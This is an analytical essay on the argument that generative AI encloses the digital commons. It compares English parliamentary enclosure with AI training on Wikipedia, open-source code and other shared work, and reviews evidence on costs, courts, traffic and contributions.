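# The enclosure critique: generative AI as privatization of the digital commons

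## Commons, enclosure, and how the argument reached AI

The enclosure critique is an argument about generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text, images or code after training on vast collections of human work. Much of that work came from people who published it for anyone to use, in encyclopedias, programming forums, open-source software and scientific papers. Critics say that AI companies have turned this shared wealth into private property, as English landowners did with common land between about 1600 and 1800. Much of the argument's moral force comes from this comparison, but the history is more complicated than the comparison suggests, so this section starts with the enclosure of English land.

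### The English commons and who could use them

A commons is a resource that a community shares and governs by its own rules. No single private owner fully controls it, but its use is not unrestricted. On an English manor, the lord held the freehold of the rough grazing land, but commoners owned rights to use it. J. M. Neeson (1993), in *Commoners*, quotes the old legal phrase for such a right: "to eat the grass with the mouths of his cattle".

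Similar rights applied to ploughed land. Farmers owned or rented long, thin strips scattered across big open fields, and after the harvest anyone with common rights could graze animals on the stubble. Hay meadows worked the same way. *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) also lists rights to cut turf and gorse and to dig stone, clay and sand for building.

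Common rights belonged only to households that held land in the common fields or lived in certain cottages that came with rights, as Shaw-Taylor (2025) explains in *Who had access to common land?* The manor court, which made the village's by-laws, decided how many animals each holder could graze. Under the medieval custom, commoners could graze as many as they could feed through the winter from their own holdings. Later courts tended to set a fixed quota, called a stint. A cottage was typically allowed two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep, and a farmer about one cow per 30 acres held in the open fields.

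At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire in 1798, labourers made up 64% of the adult men but at most 18% of the tenants of cottages with common rights. Farmers held 69% of those tenancies, and some had two, three or five cottages each. Shaw-Taylor's earlier *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001) documented ten Midlands settlements where most labourers had no common rights either. Shaw-Taylor estimates that 85% of farm labourers had no access to common land by the end of the 18th century.

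The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the commons its bad name with *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which argued that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". Hardin imagined a rational herdsman deciding whether to add an animal to a pasture open to everyone. The owner gets the whole gain from the extra animal, say +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. If ten herdsmen share a loss of 1, the owner loses only 0.1 and still comes out 0.9 ahead, so the owner adds the animal. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and they keep adding animals until the grass is gone.

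Hardin's argument holds only if nobody can stop the herdsman from adding animals, and a stint, which limits how many animals each person may graze, does stop him. Hardin more or less accepted this in a later entry for Econlib, an online economics library, where he confined his claim to an "unmanaged commons" and granted that stinting had protected some of England's old pastures.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom did the most to show how common such management is. For *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied fisheries, irrigation systems and other resources that their users had run for generations. She looked first for particular rules that worked everywhere and could not find any. What the lasting systems had in common was more general. A table of *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* condenses her conditions to eight:

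- The resource has clear boundaries, and so does the group with rights to it.
- What each user may take fits local conditions and what that user puts in.
- Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
- Penalties for breaking the rules depend on how serious the offence is.
- Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
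- Outside authorities leave users free to make their own institutions.
- In larger systems, these tasks sit in layers, with local bodies inside wider ones.

English manors met several of Ostrom's conditions through their stints (limits on grazing) and courts. The first condition, a clear boundary, protected the pasture from ruin but also excluded most labourers' cows. Ostrom's finding is about survival, and a commons can last for centuries while producing less than it could, which is roughly what advocates of enclosure said about the open fields.

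### How enclosure worked, and who gained

Enclosure converts a shared resource into private property and ends the rights of those who used it. Landowners had been enclosing land by agreement since the 12th century, but from the 1750s they normally did it by Act of Parliament. The UK Parliament's *Enclosing the land* reports more than 5,200 enclosure bills between 1604 and 1914, covering 6.8 million acres, or about a fifth of England. McCloskey (1972), in *The Enclosure of Open Fields*, estimates that there were at least as many voluntary agreements.

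An Act could overrule objectors, whereas enclosing a whole parish by agreement required every landowner's consent. To get an Act, the promoters drafted a bill, fixed their petition to the church door for three summer Sundays, and sent Parliament a list of which landowners were for and against. By convention, a bill was expected to have three-quarters or four-fifths of landowners in favour, measured by the value of their land, so one large owner could outvote dozens of small ones. A committee of MPs checked the bill against procedural rules. If the bill passed, commissioners (usually three) heard claims, had the parish surveyed, and issued an award that gave each owner a compact block of land and abolished the common rights.

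People with recognised rights got land in return, but had to pay for the survey, the commissioners, the new roads and the fences. Heldring and colleagues put the cost at an average of at least £12 an acre. For a 20-acre farm that came to £240, almost five years' income, and some small owners probably had to sell. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2023) cites earlier work showing that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that were not enclosed. At Barton-upon-Humber, three families owned 63% of the parish once the commissioners had finished.

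It is harder to say what the poorest lost. If most labourers had no common rights, Shaw-Taylor points out, enclosure took none from them. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, estimate that in 1600 the common waste open to the landless made up only 4% of England's land, most of it marginal. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, estimated the value of what common rights brought in, noted that women and children did most of the work of using them, and concluded that their loss made whole families more dependent on wages. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Shaw-Taylor counted formal rights of pasture. A family with no right to graze a cow might still have gathered fuel from the waste, and even marginal land could matter a good deal to people who had no other.

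The historian E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery", and said in the same sentence that it followed fair rules of property and law that property owners had laid down. Heldring and colleagues object that "robbery" is the wrong word because scholars now find little corruption in the process, but Thompson did not allege corruption. A procedure that counts votes by the value of land can be run honestly and still take something from people who have no land.

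Economic historians have mostly asked instead whether the land produced more afterwards. Contemporary reports suggested that rents roughly doubled. McCloskey, in a 1989 estimate that Heldring and colleagues recount, multiplied that rise by land's share of national income, about 30%, and got a productivity gain of about 30%, though other inputs bring it as low as 6.5%. Allen (1982) doubted that rents measured efficiency at all. Enclosure cancelled the old leases, so if tenants had been paying less than the land was worth, a higher rent might only mean that the landlord was taking money the tenant used to keep. Allen compared 231 farms that the agricultural writer Arthur Young had described around 1770 and found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed ones. Young met the farmers at York races, but nothing else is known about how he picked the farms.

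All such comparisons have a selection problem, since the parishes that applied for an Act were probably the ones with most to gain. Heldring and colleagues tried to address this by using the success rate of petitions from nearby parishes, whose bills would have gone before similar committees of MPs. That rate affected a parish's chance of enclosure but should have had little to do with its soil or its farmers. Among parishes whose enclosure depended on this rate, they estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45%. It also raised inequality in the value of landholdings by 22 points on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 100 for a single owner; the average had been 74. Across all parishes, they estimate that the effect on yields was 75 to 78% smaller, which works out at 10 or 11%. That is the better guide to enclosure in general, and it is compatible with Thompson's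 argument, since farming improved somewhat while ownership became much more concentrated.

### From pasture to information

Grass is a rival good because what one cow eats, another cannot. A theorem is non-rival, since one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Wikipedia is also non-rival, so it doesn't need to limit its readers the way a common pasture limits grazing. Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep other people out at reasonable cost, which is hard to do with published information.

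The digital commons is the online knowledge, code and media that many people build and anyone may use. Wikipedia is part of it, and needs people to write it, check it and pay for the servers. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) also includes in the term the communities that curate and update these collections. This makes sense, since an encyclopedia that nobody edits soon goes out of date.

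In "Coase's Penguin" (2002), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler asked why people would work without pay or a boss, using the operating system Linux as his main case. Economists usually explained production by firms, where managers assign the work, or by markets, where prices guide it. Volunteers had built Linux largely without either, and it was good enough to compare with Microsoft's Windows. Benkler called this peer production. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) summarises his claim as follows: loosely organised contributors can outperform both firms and markets when a good needs many small pieces of varied expertise. Benkler considered academic science the most important example.

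Peer production has a version of the overgrazing problem. Bad work will swamp the good unless someone screens contributions, for example by reviewing code or refereeing papers. Williams, following Benkler, also warns of "defectors", who appropriate the wealth of a commons for private gain.

Writers applied the word "enclosure" to information before they applied it to AI. In 2003 the legal scholar James Boyle described a "second enclosure movement," in which intellectual property law had spread over the 20th century to many human creations it had not covered before. Williams thinks the parallel is only partial, because it is hard to show that stronger copyright destroyed anyone's way of life, and stronger protection may have helped some writers and artists earn a living.

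Programmers, meanwhile, had found a way to use copyright for the opposite purpose. Whoever writes a program holds the copyright in it and can set terms for copying. Under a copyleft, or share-alike, licence such as the GNU General Public License, anyone may use, change and pass on the program, but anyone who distributes an adapted version must offer it on the same free terms. A company can therefore sell copies, but it cannot distribute an improved version on terms that stop the original programmers from using and changing it. However, a copyleft licence binds only where copyright requires permission. If the law lets companies train models on such code without asking, the share-alike condition does not apply to that training.

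### The argument reaches AI

Within months of ChatGPT's release, Huang and Siddarth (2023) set out most of the critique in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*. They argued that the models depend on shared material, may degrade it, and come with no process for returning value to those who made it. They counted both Reddit threads and *The Guardian*'s journalism as part of the commons. This broad definition creates a problem for the enclosure argument, because a newspaper that loses money to an AI company looks more like an injured landowner than a commoner. In the same year, McKelvey and Hunt pointed out in *ChatGPT's Infrastructural Ambitions* that openness had helped the companies. Common Crawl, a non-profit, archives the web so that anyone can study it, and firms building subscription products have used that archive.

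The closest example to literal enclosure is in digitised books, where firms are shutting others out of works that belonged to everyone. Noroozian and colleagues, who include Paul Keller, co-founder of the European think tank Open Future, cite the think tank's 2024 report about Google Books. They say that commercial firms handle much of the digitised public-domain literature and claim exclusive use of it for AI training.

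*The Third Enclosure Movement*, a preliminary abstract by Katyal, Morten and Dean, adds trade secrecy, which lets companies keep secret what they have built with public data. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) distinguishes two practices that had both been called enclosure. In extractive enclosure, dominant technology companies use shared knowledge as free raw material for products they control. In defensive enclosure, owners or hosts close previously open material to keep AI companies out.

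Williams, an astronomer writing for other scientists in October 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument and is the most candid about where the analogy is weak. Williams concedes that AI companies build a new resource rather than seize an existing one. The case rests on the scale of the private gain and on what happens to the people who maintain the commons, such as the volunteers and journal editors who now have to sort through large numbers of machine-written submissions. If that work becomes intolerable or pointless, a way of life is lost with it, so Williams thinks AI resembles the first enclosure more than the growth of copyright does. Like Thompson, Williams sets legality aside, writing, "That which is legal may still be unjust."

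These writers differ in emphasis, but one argument runs through most of their work:

1. Generative AI models depend on the digital commons.
2. The companies that build the models privatize them and most of the gain. (Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a partial exception.)
3. This weakens the commons and those who sustain it. Copying a text leaves the original where it was, so the harm has to come by some other route, such as lost contributors or higher costs.
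4. Taking shared wealth in this way, without return, is unjust, whether or not it is lawful.
5. So it is an enclosure, and it calls for a remedy.

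## Does a private model take anything from the commons?

The first premise, that generative models depend on the digital commons, is the easiest to defend. Williams cites a legal filing in which OpenAI said it "would be impossible" to train today's leading models without copyrighted material. Copyrighted material includes most of the commons, because Wikipedia's editors and free-software programmers hold copyright in their work and license it to everyone. It is much harder to say how much of a model's value comes from that work.

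### What the training text would cost

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, tried to put a price on it. They asked what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text from scratch, and chose their assumptions to keep the answer low. Their imaginary writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. Quality does not count, so a word of spam costs as much as a word of a textbook. The formula is:

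cost = number of words ÷ 30 ÷ 60 × $3.85

At this rate, typing the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560. The 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, almost 400 times as much. Language models train on far more text. Meta reported training Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. At the usual estimate of three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 11 trillion words, which would take 6.25 billion hours to type and cost $24 billion in wages.

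Kandpal and Raffel compared such bills with the cost of training for 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. The bill for the text was always at least ten times the cost of training. The ratio was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 6,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A high ratio can simply mean that the training was cheap. If DeepSeek had wasted enough computing power to double its training costs, its ratio would have fallen to about 3,000 with the same text.

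Williams infers from this work that the training material accounts for most of a model's value and that what happens inside the companies is incidental. That doesn't follow. Replacement cost is what a company would have to spend if all the free text vanished and it insisted on buying the same quantity again. In that situation, a company would instead buy less text of higher quality. And because a model needs both text and computation, the cost of each is a poor guide to how much credit it deserves. Williams also notes that the companies all start from much the same public data, such as the Common Crawl archive. That shared data can explain why these models exist at all, but not why one is better than another. The first premise therefore holds, but it doesn't establish what percentage of a model's value comes from the commons.

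Replacement cost also doesn't determine what anyone is owed. Kandpal and Raffel, who favour payment, give the example of a software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, speeds up the company's product and gets a raise. Nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share. The comparison is weaker when a model answers questions that readers used to bring to the blog, because the engineer did not take the blogger's audience. Kandpal and Raffel also accept that a permissive licence may reduce any duty to pay. This is awkward for the enclosure critique, because it gives the people who shared most freely the weakest claim to wages. If they have a claim, it is more likely to be for the upkeep of what they built.

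### What the companies keep private

People who use a closed model send it a prompt and get an answer, but they never receive the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine what the model produces. Most companies also keep secret the details of their training data, their methods for filtering it, and much of their code.

They protect these mainly as trade secrets. A trade secret is information that a company has kept from its competitors and that is valuable because they don't have it, as Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. Companies do not have to register their secrets, and Katyal and colleagues point out that nobody tests a claim to one until it reaches a court. California now requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources. OpenAI and Anthropic published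 theirs, but Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that its choice of datasets was a trade secret and that disclosure would destroy its value. Hattingh doubts that such a general summary would reveal much. Secrecy also weakens contributors, who cannot bargain over the use of their work if they cannot find out whether a company used it.

Keeping a model secret is different from owning it. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably covers neither a model's weights nor its outputs. An enclosure award gave a landowner legal title to a field, whereas an AI company has control of its servers and a contract with its customers.

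In those contracts, companies restrict others from using their work as they used everyone else's. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* forbid "Using Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic likewise forbids customers to use its services to train AI models or build competing products. In February 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train on the answers. Anthropic described this technique, called distillation, as "widely used and legitimate" in general. The computer scientist Nick Vincent has called the industry's double standard "arguably hypocrisy".

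The companies can argue that their customers agreed to the terms and that opening fake accounts is deception, whereas someone who puts a page on the open web has made no contract with its readers. But many site owners did refuse copying through robots.txt, a file that lists what a site does not want crawlers to copy, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI crawlers routinely ignored it.

The restrictions on outputs may also be weaker than they look. Henderson and Lemley note that the restrictions bind only people who accepted them, so if a customer posts a model's answers online, a rival who never accepted them can collect the answers. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* adds that if the answers have no human author, and therefore no copyright, training on them probably isn't infringement.

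A company cannot easily argue that learning from published text takes nothing from anyone and then object when others learn from its model's outputs. It could be consistent either by letting rivals train on those outputs or by asking permission before it trains on other people's writing, so the asymmetry does not show which rule is right.

### Is anything missing afterwards?

The argument that learning takes nothing is nevertheless the main objection to the critique. Enclosing a pasture deprived commoners of grazing, but training a model on Wikipedia leaves every article free for anyone to read, copy and edit, and for rival companies to train on. Readers lose no rights. The model is private, but so is a novel written after years of reading in a public library. Anyone who calls training a taking has to identify someone who now has less. Williams concedes that "in a limited view" the existing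 commons is untouched.

Critics can reply that although articles are non-rival, they depend on people with limited time to write and check them. An editor who spends an evening sorting machine-written submissions cannot spend it fixing articles. Readers' attention is limited too, and someone who gets the answer from a chatbot is not on the site, where they might have corrected a mistake or given money. Crawlers also take up server capacity that the host has to pay for.

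Botero Arcila's *Who Owns Generative AI Training Data?* connects this to the theory of open commons, which anyone may use. Opening a resource to everyone makes sense if the benefits of wide use outweigh the harm from congestion and pollution. Information used to meet that condition easily, but Botero Arcila worries that AI could make it harder to tell whether it still does.

The critics have been a bit careless about whether the commons is rival. Huang and Siddarth define a commons as both rival and non-excludable, but soon afterwards describe digital goods as non-rival. Williams calls information non-rival from the start. Botero Arcila adds that data, unlike information in general, is excludable, because its holder can encrypt it or put it behind legal terms. These definitions are compatible if they apply to different parts of the same institution. For example, Wikipedia's text is non-rival,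 but its servers and its volunteers' time are rival.

But accepting this reply means conceding that training itself takes nothing from the commons. If a company downloaded a single copy of Wikipedia without straining its servers, and the people who used its chatbot went on reading and editing Wikipedia exactly as before, nobody would have lost anything. The case for harm therefore has to rest on what AI products and crawlers do to the people and machines that keep a commons running.

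### Consent, benefits and competition

Many contributors agreed to commercial use in advance. Licences such as MIT (for software), Creative Commons Attribution and Wikipedia's share-alike licence let companies sell what they build from the licensed work. Some authors are happy with the result. Botero Arcila quotes the writer Ian Bogost, who counts unpredictable uses of one's work among the pleasures of authorship.

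However, most free licences have conditions. They usually require users to give credit, and sometimes to share adapted versions. A chatbot's answer often does neither. Botero Arcila argues that "free to enter" never had to mean free riding, and gives copyleft as an example of making heavy users replenish the commons. So consent is a strong defence where authors gave up all their rights, a weaker one where they asked for something back, and no defence for a personal web page without a licence.

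It also matters who benefits. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person got one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers estimated from the share who refused at each price that users would want $124.50 on average. Multiplying by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay. An update by Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure at $183 billion for July 2026, with more users but slightly less value per user.

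The main vendors' consumer revenue for 2025 was an estimated $14.2 billion worldwide. That figure excludes sales to businesses, and the survey answers were hypothetical, but the gap is large enough that companies probably do not keep most of the gain from consumer chatbots, which casts doubt on the second premise.

The gain is very uneven, though. Half of users would give up the tools for about $11 or less. The study also does not subtract harm that AI does to other people, including those who run the sites it draws on. Huang and Siddarth had already granted that users would benefit and that some would also be contributors, but still asked whether the companies owed the commons anything. The English history makes this a fair question, because higher wheat yields were good for people who ate bread but did not compensate a cottager for lost grazing. A chatbot's users also have no right to keep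 using it, and the company can raise the price or withdraw it.

Another objection is that no company can monopolize a resource that is open to all. Abbott and Marar make this case in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. GPT-4 had a commanding lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 seventeen labs had models that outperformed it. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, cites Stanford figures showing that open-weight models also narrowed their gap behind the best closed models on some benchmarks, from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

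Use has stayed much more concentrated than capability. Abbott and Marar themselves report that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, which both run on OpenAI's models, had 73.9% of chatbot use in December 2025. But even perfect competition would answer only part of the critique. English farmland had many owners after enclosure, but a labourer could not graze a cow on any of their fields. Similarly, competition limits what AI companies can charge, but it doesn't give the people who wrote the training text any say in what those companies do.

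Requiring every developer to pay for training text could leave the field to the richest firms. By Kandpal and Raffel's low estimate, the bill would exceed a tenth of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they examined, and would exceed total annual revenue at three.

Finally, one can argue that AI gives something back to the commons. Williams grants that it has produced a "staggering array" of new mathematics, and once someone publishes a proof, anyone can use it. On this view, AI companies resemble fertilizer companies, which sell a product that makes the common field more productive. Williams replies that research, like subsistence farming, is mostly not done for profit, while the companies aim to make fortunes.

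A company's motives for giving back to the commons are a weak objection, because they don't determine whether the commons improves. A stronger objection is that companies give back voluntarily and choose who benefits, whereas copyleft obliges people to share. New theorems, for example, enrich mathematics but do nothing for the volunteers who run a programming forum.

### Three test cases

Williams mentions a film about Sherlock Holmes as an older example of commercial use of the commons. The studio borrows a character who belongs to everyone, owns the film and keeps the revenue. Anyone else can still write a Holmes story, and the film may lead a few viewers to read the books. Hardly anybody would call this enclosure, so enclosure must involve more than private profit from shared material. Williams answers that AI does the same thing on an industrial scale, and without any way to ask permission.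 But scale matters only if it changes the effects. One film does not stop people from reading Conan Doyle, while an AI product that answers most questions might stop them from visiting the sites it was trained on.

A closed model trained on copyleft code is a harder case. Customers send their prompts to the AI company's servers, so the company doesn't distribute the model and may never trigger the licence's share-alike condition. It is also unclear whether the model's weights count as an adapted version of the code. Long before generative AI, web companies used the same gap to run modified free software on their own servers without releasing their changes, and some programmers adopted a stricter licence to stop them. The programmers whose code trained the model still have that code, but the company has benefited from it without sharing its own work in return. The charge of injustice therefore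 has some force here, even if nobody can show that the commons has shrunk.

The weights of an open-weight model trained on Wikipedia are public, so little about it is private except the training data and methods, which many developers still withhold. (Apertus and OLMo are exceptions.) But the model may be hard to keep in the commons. Henderson and Lemley point out that a copyleft licence on weights means little if the weights have no copyright, so the developer might be unable to stop a company from making an improved version private. A model can also harm a commons without enclosing anything, because readers who get an answer from an open-weight chatbot bypass Wikipedia just as ChatGPT's users do.

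### What the courts have decided

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta on the evidence the plaintiffs had presented, but warned that training on books without permission would often be illegal.

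The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use, reached the opposite conclusion on 29 September 2026. It held that ROSS Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research tool on headnotes (short summaries of points in court decisions) from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The court called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and the ruling may have little bearing on chatbots. ROSS's tool did not generate text, and it competed directly with Westlaw, as Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*.

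Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. The case is odd from the point of view of the commons because Thomson Reuters had built a private product on public court decisions, and the court protected that product from another company that wanted to build on its summaries.

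None of these rulings settles whether the companies have treated the commons fairly, because copyright protects owners. The Anthropic settlement pays people with rights in books, but not someone who has spent ten years correcting Wikipedia's chemistry articles under a free licence. That editor gave permission for reuse and has no sales to lose, so copyright offers them little. Their complaint would be that companies that rely on shared work should help maintain it, and no one has asked a court to decide that.

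## Does AI weaken the commons it draws on?

Because training a model on Wikipedia does not change Wikipedia, any harm has to come through its readers, volunteers or servers. A site can lose a tenth of its readers without losing any editors, so visits, contributions, quality and running costs each need separate evidence.

### The paradox of reuse

Wikipedia's volunteers come from its readers. People arrive at an article from a search engine and notice a mistake or a fundraising banner. A few become editors or donors, and their contributions bring in more readers. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) call this a knowledge loop in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, a white paper for the Swiss Wikimedia association. If a search engine or chatbot gives the answer itself, the reader never reaches the site. As Wikipedia's text becomes more useful elsewhere, fewer people may come to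 maintain it.

This paradox of reuse predates ChatGPT. Google began showing Wikipedia content directly in its search results in 2012, and McMahon and colleagues studied how much the two sites depended on each other in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (2017).

The paradox does damage only if AI answers reduce visits and fewer visits lead to fewer contributions. The best evidence that audience affects contributions comes from China. Zhang and Zhu (2011) found that after the Chinese government blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2005, editors outside the mainland, who could still use it, cut their contributions by about 43%. The block suddenly removed a huge part of the audience and many fellow editors, so a small drop in readers would presumably have a much smaller effect. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that nobody has measured precisely how much Wikipedia gains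 from the loop.

### Visits

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much traffic Wikipedia lost to AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that Google puts above its ordinary links. Google made them standard for American users in May 2024 but only began doing so in the European Union in early 2025. Wikimedia's data give an article's language but not the reader's country, so the researchers used language as a stand-in for country. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German and French editions live in Europe.

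They matched 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German, and 530,873 in both English and French, and counted visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024. Comparing versions of the same article helps to cancel out changes in how interesting its subject is. The averages for the German comparison show how the method works:

| | Monthly search visits per article, before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
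|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English articles kept 84.3% of their search visits and German ones kept 89.2%, so English fell by about 5.45% relative to German (84.3/89.2 = 0.945) and by 4.82% relative to French. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Attributing the whole English decline to AI Overviews would have overstated their effect about threefold.

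The estimate is an average that includes many people who never saw an AI Overview, because most readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google showed the summaries for only some searches. The effect on searches that showed one was probably larger. In a two-week experiment with 1,000 users, described by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Agarwal and Sen (2026) found a substantial drop in clicks on ordinary results.

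The method also assumes that, without AI Overviews, English and German traffic would have kept moving in parallel. The result holds if the two would have diverged by up to 40% of the largest shift seen before May 2024 (35% for French), a reasonable but not huge margin. The data end in December 2024, and Google has since extended the feature to many more countries.

More recent figures show larger declines but are weaker evidence of the cause. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views across all Wikipedias fell by 8% in 2025, and by an average of 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. May 2026 had 12.4 billion, the lowest monthly figure since the count began in 2015. These figures have no comparison group, and a product manager at the Wikimedia Foundation blames social media as well as generative AI. Younger people also increasingly prefer video. The 5% covers visits from search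 engines, while the 8% covers all human page views, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much of the decline had other causes.

### Contributions

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has declined far more than Wikipedia. At its peak it received over 200,000 questions a month. After late 2022 the monthly number fell by more than 75%, and by early 2025 it was back to its level when the site opened in 2008.

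AI may not have caused all of this decline, because questions were already falling before ChatGPT. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona et al., 2024) compared Stack Overflow with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch et al., 2024) also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in Reddit's programming communities. Both studies cover only ChatGPT's first months, so most of the 75% fall has no causal estimate, although better coding tools seem the most likely explanation.

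The loss matters because the answers used to be public. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of a public forum, the answer may be just as good, but nobody else can find it, correct it or learn from it, and the AI company may keep a record of the exchange. This resembles enclosure more than training does, because knowledge that would have entered the commons stays in private conversations. However, some of the missing questions were surely repeats that nobody needed.

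Tarkowski and Valdelli warn that Wikipedia will decline as Stack Overflow has if it does not act. This is less likely because people contribute to the two sites for different reasons. On Stack Overflow, people contribute by asking the questions they need answered, so a chatbot that solves someone's problem immediately removes a contribution. Wikipedia's editors mostly write because they want to, and chatbots don't change that. Chatbots affect Wikipedia more slowly, by reducing the number of readers who might discover that they like editing.

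So far there is little sign that AI has weakened the coordination work behind English Wikipedia. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined records from 2001 to July 2025 of the pages where editors discuss articles, talk to each other and settle policy. Just after ChatGPT's release, edits to policy pages fell by 22% relative to article edits, and edits to policy discussions by 25%, but they found no lasting change in either trend. Editing had peaked around 2007, so much of Wikipedia's trouble in keeping volunteers predates generative AI.

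Reeves and colleagues compared policy work with article editing, so their comparison would have shown no effect if ChatGPT had reduced both by the same percentage. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Lyu and colleagues (2025) did study articles and found that, among recent, popular ones, those most similar to ChatGPT's output lost more views than the others. The evidence that people also edited them less was weaker.

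Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report that Zhang and colleagues (2026) found more comments and more commenters in Reddit communities exposed to AI Overviews. Reddit seldom ranked at the top of ordinary search results, but AI Overviews often link to it, and it has a data-sharing agreement with Google. Wikipedia already ranked near the top, so it had more visits to lose. AI answers can evidently send people to a community as well as keep them away.

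Tarkowski and Valdelli also fear that Wikipedia is becoming a "dark commons", which supplies AI systems without getting credit or anything else in return. People would still rely on Wikipedia's work but would no longer know it, and AI companies would decide which parts to use and how to present them. This could happen even if every editor stayed. The worry about power is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the commons is shrinking, because an encyclopedia could be well maintained even if most of its users didn't know they were using it.

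### Machine-written submissions

Generative AI also brings in unwanted contributions. Williams compares them to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with requests, except that here they overwhelm the volunteers who decide what to accept. An AI tool can produce a plausible change to a program in a minute, but the maintainer may need an hour to discover that it is wrong. Open-source projects also receive AI-written reports of security flaws.

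Several institutions have changed their rules in response. In March 2026, English Wikipedia's editors banned nearly all contributions written with language models. The computer science section of arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals publish them, tightened its rules on review articles in 2025 after receiving many poor submissions. In October 2026, arXiv limited how often anyone could submit. Williams also cites a count of more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025.

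These rules are good evidence that screening has become more work, but weaker evidence that readers now get worse articles, because the screening may be succeeding. The clearest damage to quality is in small languages, which have few people to screen articles. Tarkowski and Valdelli cite editors of four African-language Wikipedias who estimated that 40 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The administrators of the Greenlandic Wikipedia closed it in September 2025 because AI-generated text was harming the language. Small Wikipedias are often the only structured text in their languages, so developers train models on them, and bad translations can make the next model translate badly too.

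The flood of AI-generated text harms the commons, but it is odd to count it as part of the new enclosure, as Williams does. The people sending in the text are users of AI, and some of them probably mean well. They could do the same with an open-weight model that belongs to nobody in particular, so changing who owns the models would not stop the flood.

### Running costs

Crawlers do the most direct damage, since servers are one of the rival parts of the commons. According to an April 2025 count by the Wikimedia Foundation, bots make up 35% of Wikimedia's traffic but 65% of the traffic that costs most to serve, so a bot's request is about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be expensive. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages on servers close to its readers, which makes most human visits cheap. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which cost more because they have to come from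 the central servers.

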